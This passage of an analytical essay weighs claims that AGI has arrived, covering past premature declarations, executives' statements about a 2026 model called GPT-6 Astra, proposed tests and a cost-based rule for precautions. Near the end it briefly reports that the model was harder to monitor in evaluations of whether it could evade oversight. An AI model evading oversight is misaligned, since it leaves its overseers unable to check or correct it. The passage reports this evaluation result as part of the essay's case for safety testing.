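Explaining a process doesn't make it unintelligent. If neuroscientists one day explain every step by which a person proves a theorem, we won't conclude that she can't think. An observer who rejects machines merely because their workings are known will reject intelligent ones too. We can guard against this by asking the observer to say beforehand what would count as success, and why a narrower system couldn't achieve it.

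Sceptics have made mistaken predictions too. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, correctly, that no chess program could play even amateur chess, but a program written at MIT beat him in 1967. Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) is subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Muehlhauser nevertheless finds that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and that AI researchers often misrepresented him. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), itself a sceptical forecast, cites experts who wrongly called flight and space travel impossible.

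People can also declare success too early by lowering the standard. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines after every advance, but that leading companies now try to erase it. Lowering the standard until an existing product meets it is the same mistake as raising it after every success, because in both cases people choose the test to get the verdict they want.

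### How much should the record count?

A simple way to use this history would be to count the declarations about Simon's machines, the perceptron, ELIZA, Eugene Goostman and LaMDA as five failures and no successes. A standard rule of thumb then gives a one in seven chance that the next declaration is true. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a short run of failures doesn't reduce the chance to zero.

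The failure rate of five out of five deserves little trust. The five declarations weren't all about the same thing, and none of them clearly claimed general intelligence. They are also famous because they failed. Most importantly, every declaration that AGI has arrived must be false until the first AGI exists, so we would see an unbroken run of failures whether AGI was a century away or due next month.

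The record is more useful for judging how much an announcement adds to what we already know. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new systems were generally intelligent, and prominent people declared success for 95 of those 100. The table shows how the value of a declaration depends on how often these people also declared success for the 900 systems that were not generally intelligent.

| False declarations among the other 900 | Share of all declarations that are true |
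|---|---|
| 45 (5%) | 68% |
| 270 (30%) | 26% |
| 855 (95%) | 10% |

Someone who thinks experts rarely declare success too early would raise their estimate from 10 to 68 per cent on hearing a declaration, while someone who knows the history might raise it only to 26 per cent. In the last row, people declare success almost regardless of what the system can do, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

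The rate of false declarations depends on which AI systems we count, and the right set is hard to choose. Developers have written many thousands of AI programs since the 1950s, and nobody declared most of them intelligent, so false declarations are very rare among all programs. They are much more common among the systems that made headlines, which are the ones we usually have to decide about.

Past false alarms are a reason to ignore an announcement that a system has general intelligence, but they are evidence against the system itself only if the same causes of error are at work again. Narrowness explains the failures of the Logic Theorist, which could only prove theorems in logic, and ELIZA, which could only hold a conversation of sorts. A single model can now do both, so that explanation doesn't apply to it in the same way.

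People may still declare success too early because a modern model can talk fluently about feelings it may not have, its maker may profit from the announcement, and success at problems that are hard for people may hide failures at easier ones. We can check for each of these, for example by using tests run by people with nothing to gain and including tasks that people find too easy to mention. If the system still does well, ELIZA's failure to understand anything in 1966 is no reason to doubt the result.

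## How should a claim that AGI has arrived be judged?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026. By Sunday night, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that trained the model, had linked it to the arrival of AGI. To judge their statements, we need to know what they meant and what testers had measured. How sure we need to be depends on what we intend to do in response.

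### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at a briefing before the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

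Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that Brockman, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

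Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X on 6 September, "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. He credited Astra in his post, mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it, and promised 400,000 more.

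The AGI Society found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman. It says he was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as "systems generally smarter than humans", but the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. OpenAI has used the "smarter than humans" phrase elsewhere, but it would do little to settle whether AGI has arrived. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age which humans the phrase refers to and what the systems are supposed to be smarter at.

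Huang had been more specific in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said we had already reached AGI (Fortune, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post didn't mention this standard. A financial analyst told her that such a company was still "a hypothetical" because nobody had seen AI build one. Huang's two claims also conflict, because Astra can't have brought AGI in September if AGI was already here in March.

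### What testers had measured

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The best independent evidence in the comparison was Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ARC Prize ran itself. OpenAI reported most of the other scores. They ranged from 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs.

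We can't read these percentages as fractions of human ability, because 41 per cent on a very hard test may be better than most people would manage, and 73 per cent on an easier one may be worse. To make that comparison, we would need human scores on the same tasks.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from dozens of occupations. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so GDPval matters more for the company's claim than a test of advanced mathematics.

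Many of the older proposals had no result for Astra. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something that its designers can't explain by its design. Some proposals need a robot. In the Wozniak coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra has no body, so failing that test would be little evidence about its intellect.

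The AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's results. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The result is much stronger evidence of what OpenAI can do than of what Astra can do. A company with separate models for proving theorems, driving cars and teaching children might still have no general system.

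The same caution applies to the AGI Society's own use of earlier GPT models. Newer models usually, but not always, do better than older ones. GPT-4o, for example, did poorly in Jones and Bergen's Turing test.

Sceptics can make this mistake too. Roytburg quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who says "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". That weekend Halperin had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he had supervised it for three hours. But GPT-5.6 was from the previous generation, so his experience provides very little evidence about a newer model whose main selling point was that it could operate a computer.

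Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another complaint from independent researchers, that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. Brockman, however, told Stratechery that many of the instructions his staff had painstakingly written for earlier models now made Astra perform worse. Both could be true, since a prompt tuned to a benchmark can be useless for office work. Testers could measure how much the scores depend on optimised prompts by also running Astra with prompts written by ordinary users and publishing both scores.

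### Who thinks AGI is here

Some researchers, such as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, thought AGI had arrived years before Huang said it had. Language models learn a single task, as chess programs do, but Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text is special because doing it well requires learning a great deal about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it leads to general ability.

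Human brains seem to be a counterexample. Musser points out that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and reasoning must be partly separate in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. This explains how training on text could produce a general system. Tests are needed to determine whether it has produced one that is good enough, and the answer depends on the standard chosen.

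Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also answered yes before Astra existed, in a comment in the journal *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that we shouldn't demand perfection or mastery of every subject from a machine, because no individual person has either, and that a general intelligence needn't resemble a human one. That is a good reply to anyone who would require a machine to outdo every expert, but it doesn't address failures at things most people can learn. A month later, language models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games, though the harness may have been part of the reason.

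Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness has a different standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, and would be more compact than a human being, read far less and learn much better. This is close to Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. But Bach's standard requires more efficiency than people have, so it describes an ideal system and is a poor minimum for AGI.

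Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The lack of a creative spark is a real objection if creativity is part of general intelligence. The other remark is an odd objection, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would easily meet most definitions of AGI. It counts against Astra only if he had asked it for a narrow range of things.

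The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected mainly to how Huang made his claim. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus did accept reports that Astra was a genuine advance, in a first reaction that the Physics Forums user gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He felt vindicated because Astra built symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had recommended for years.

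Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, but how much such failures matter depends on the definition of AGI. They would count heavily against a claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, but hardly at all against a claim that it outperforms people at most paid work, because few people are paid to do such things.

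Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is an AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her premise supports a slightly different conclusion, that Huang's statement is still too vague for anyone to say whether it is true or false.

### Ten tasks fixed in advance

One way to stop people choosing a standard to suit the verdict is to write it down before the system exists. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, did this for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Their ten tasks are:

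- follow a new film, including when to laugh, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making things up
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
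- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms
- make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no help

According to the AGI Society, they regarded success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Progress by December 2026 was uneven. Astra had learned dozens of unfamiliar games, but they were simple ones in which nothing moved until the player did. AI systems had produced huge formal proofs, but the Navier-Stokes proof is a doubtful example of the seventh task because its formal version doesn't correspond to the written one. The year's mathematical results may be the nearest thing to a Nobel-level discovery, and most of the October ones needed only a single prompt. Mathematicians still disagree about how much understanding the year's results brought.

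Several of the other tasks depend on reliability. If a system gets each citation right 99 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of briefs with 20 citations will contain at least one mistake. Somebody also has to decide whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar, which is hard without competing films to compare it with.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and the scoring supports this. Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a major prize, so a system that did all the others would score seven. To reach the pass mark of eight, it would have to do something that almost no human has ever done. Passing would therefore be impressive evidence of AGI, but a system as able as an ordinary educated adult would fail. The list would be a better test of AGI if the pass mark were seven or the prize-level tasks were left out.

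It also matters whether one system has to do all eight tasks. If a film-watching model, a legal model and a mathematical model each completed a few, the total would reflect the industry's abilities more than those of any one model.

### Profiles of many abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Marcus and colleagues, bases its standard on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology. The theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, each made up of narrower ones. The paper tests the narrow abilities directly because a system might succeed at a broad task by using one strength to cover for a weakness. The results add up to an "AGI score", where 100 per cent matches the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

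A single total can hide a serious gap. Each of the ten domains counts for a tenth, so a system with full marks in nine and nothing in long-term memory would score 90 per cent. Such a system might solve hard problems but remember nothing from one day to the next. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published their own ten faculties in March 2026, avoid this by reporting a separate result for each faculty. But nobody can tell from those results whether a system is an AGI until someone sets a minimum for each faculty.

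That minimum is easy to set too high. Suppose we required a system to match the median adult on all ten faculties. If people's scores follow a bell curve and any two have a correlation of 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists find, only one adult in eleven would pass.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend heavily on which abilities are required, as memory shows. *A Definition of AGI* counts long-term memory storage among the worst deficits of current models. Brockman thinks that as long as a system can learn from its user and adapt, whether it stores memories in its network or in written notes is a detail. He told Stratechery that notes had worked far better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

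If we judge a system only by what it does, Brockman is right in principle. A person with amnesia who kept perfect notes might do her job well. But some knowledge is hard to write down, such as how an experienced editor can tell that a paragraph is going wrong. To see whether a system's notes make up for its missing memory, testers could give it the same job for three months, correct its mistakes in the first week, and check whether it repeats them in the twelfth.

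Batteries borrowed from human psychology also face the objection that Mancoridis and colleagues raised about exams, since a machine's misunderstandings may not resemble ours.

### Unseen tasks, panels and markets

Developers can prepare for any published list or battery of tests. Andrew Ng's proposal, in which a judge invents several days of work and keeps it secret, makes preparing much harder, but one judge's task may happen to suit the machine.

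Testers could reduce the role of luck by drawing many tasks at random from a wide range of jobs. If they set 20 tasks and required a system to pass at least 18, a system that could do 95 per cent of such tasks would pass the test about 92 per cent of the time, while one that could do only 70 per cent would pass less than 4 per cent of the time. The testers could publish the pass mark and the method of drawing tasks in advance, so that nobody could move the threshold later, and keep the tasks themselves secret so that nobody could train a system for them.

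OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI. They agreed to this in October 2025, but their announcement did not name the experts or the test they would use. Under their earlier agreement, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason never to accept the declaration.

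The panel apparently never judged a claim that AGI had arrived. The companies revised their agreement again, and Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, according to the report that Siegler quotes. A panel could have demanded access to the model and commissioned new tests. It would still have needed a definition, because without one, experts as well informed as Agüera y Arcas and Bach would have disagreed about the same results. Without the panel, nobody has the job of checking if OpenAI's president says the AGI era has begun.

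Halperin suggests also gauging investors' expectations from real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), which should rise if people expect AI to make the economy grow much faster. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates. Roytburg reports that Astra's release hardly moved real rates. She also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases.

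This is fairly good evidence that investors didn't expect explosive economic growth, but weak evidence about what Astra can do. An AGI might spread slowly through the economy because of laws, habits or a shortage of chips, and investors could fail to recognise one.

### What each mistake costs

Because none of these methods gives certainty, people have to act on a probability. They may accept a false claim or reject a true one, and these mistakes cause different harms.

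If we wrongly conclude that a system is an AGI, employers may give it work it can't do, and investors may fund a bubble whose collapse sets back useful research. Students may abandon careers in which people are still needed. People who have heard several false announcements may ignore a true one.

If we wrongly conclude that a system isn't an AGI, we may leave it poorly guarded and monitored, and governments may have no plan for its effects on jobs or security. We may also miss the medical research and other work it could have done.

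Let p be the probability that the system has general intelligence. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. Then:

- acting as if the system is an AGI has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP
- not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN

Acting is better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so we should act when

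p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, we should act when the probability that the system is an AGI exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. At a probability of 20 per cent, the expected loss is 0.8 if we act and 1.8 if we don't, counting a false alarm as a loss of 1. We should therefore act, even though the system probably isn't an AGI.

The consequences of a wrong judgement depend on the decision being made, so each decision has its own threshold. The figures in this table are invented, but the differences between them are plausible.

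| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let outsiders test the system's security before release | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Restrict access for a few weeks | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Announce that AGI has arrived | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Let the system run a hospital unsupervised | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Someone who puts the probability at 20 per cent should take the first two steps but not the other two. Preparing for an AGI is consistent with refusing to say that one exists.

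The rule also helps explain why some people declare success so readily. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web. A false declaration would cause Huang some embarrassment, but enthusiasm for AI sells chips, so he could reasonably declare that AGI has arrived when he thinks it less likely than a cautious scientist would require. We therefore learn less from hearing his claim, although, as The Next Web says, this doesn't make it false.

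OpenAI's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before the launch, though he also said AGI was "sort of" here. Walsh replied in Information Age that the term isn't so meaningless to a company that needs to raise money.

### Precautions before a declaration

A precaution usually costs something whether or not it is needed. Suppose an extra month of security work costs 1 unit and would prevent 10 units of harm if the system were an AGI. The work is then worth doing if the probability that the system is an AGI is above 10 per cent. If the work would prevent only 4 units of harm, that threshold rises to 25 per cent. Even a severe danger therefore doesn't justify a precaution that would do little to reduce it.

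Early precautions also make it safer to wait before declaring that AGI has arrived. Suppose a false announcement would do 4 units of harm, and a missed one would also do 4 because nobody would prepare without it. The threshold for announcing is then a 50 per cent probability that AGI has arrived. If good security and monitoring are already in place, a missed announcement might do only 1 unit of harm, and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. People who want to avoid premature declarations therefore have a reason to support precautions, which allow more time to examine the evidence.

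Many precautions don't depend on whether a system is an AGI. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, which Axios explains as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company had slowed the release to add safety tests, and at first it gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest of these abilities. Brockman told Stratechery that it had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. These precautions would have made sense even if Astra had no abilities outside cybersecurity.

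Other risks do grow with generality, because a system that can plan, persuade and write software has more ways to cause harm, and its developers can't test them all. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. On the day Huang declared that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. His argument, which doesn't depend on whether AGI has arrived, was that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

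The rule's obvious weakness is that anyone can justify almost any precaution by assuming a large enough disaster. If a miss does a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and we could never rule out general intelligence that firmly. Nobody knows the size of these harms accurately, and the people who estimate them often have an interest in the answer. Precautions that are easy to carry out and reverse, such as outside testing and limited early access, should therefore come first, and more burdensome ones should require better evidence. Live Science reported in October that safety concerns had led OpenAI to abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A decision like that delays whatever good the model would have done, so the company should be able to say which danger it found and what evidence would change its mind.
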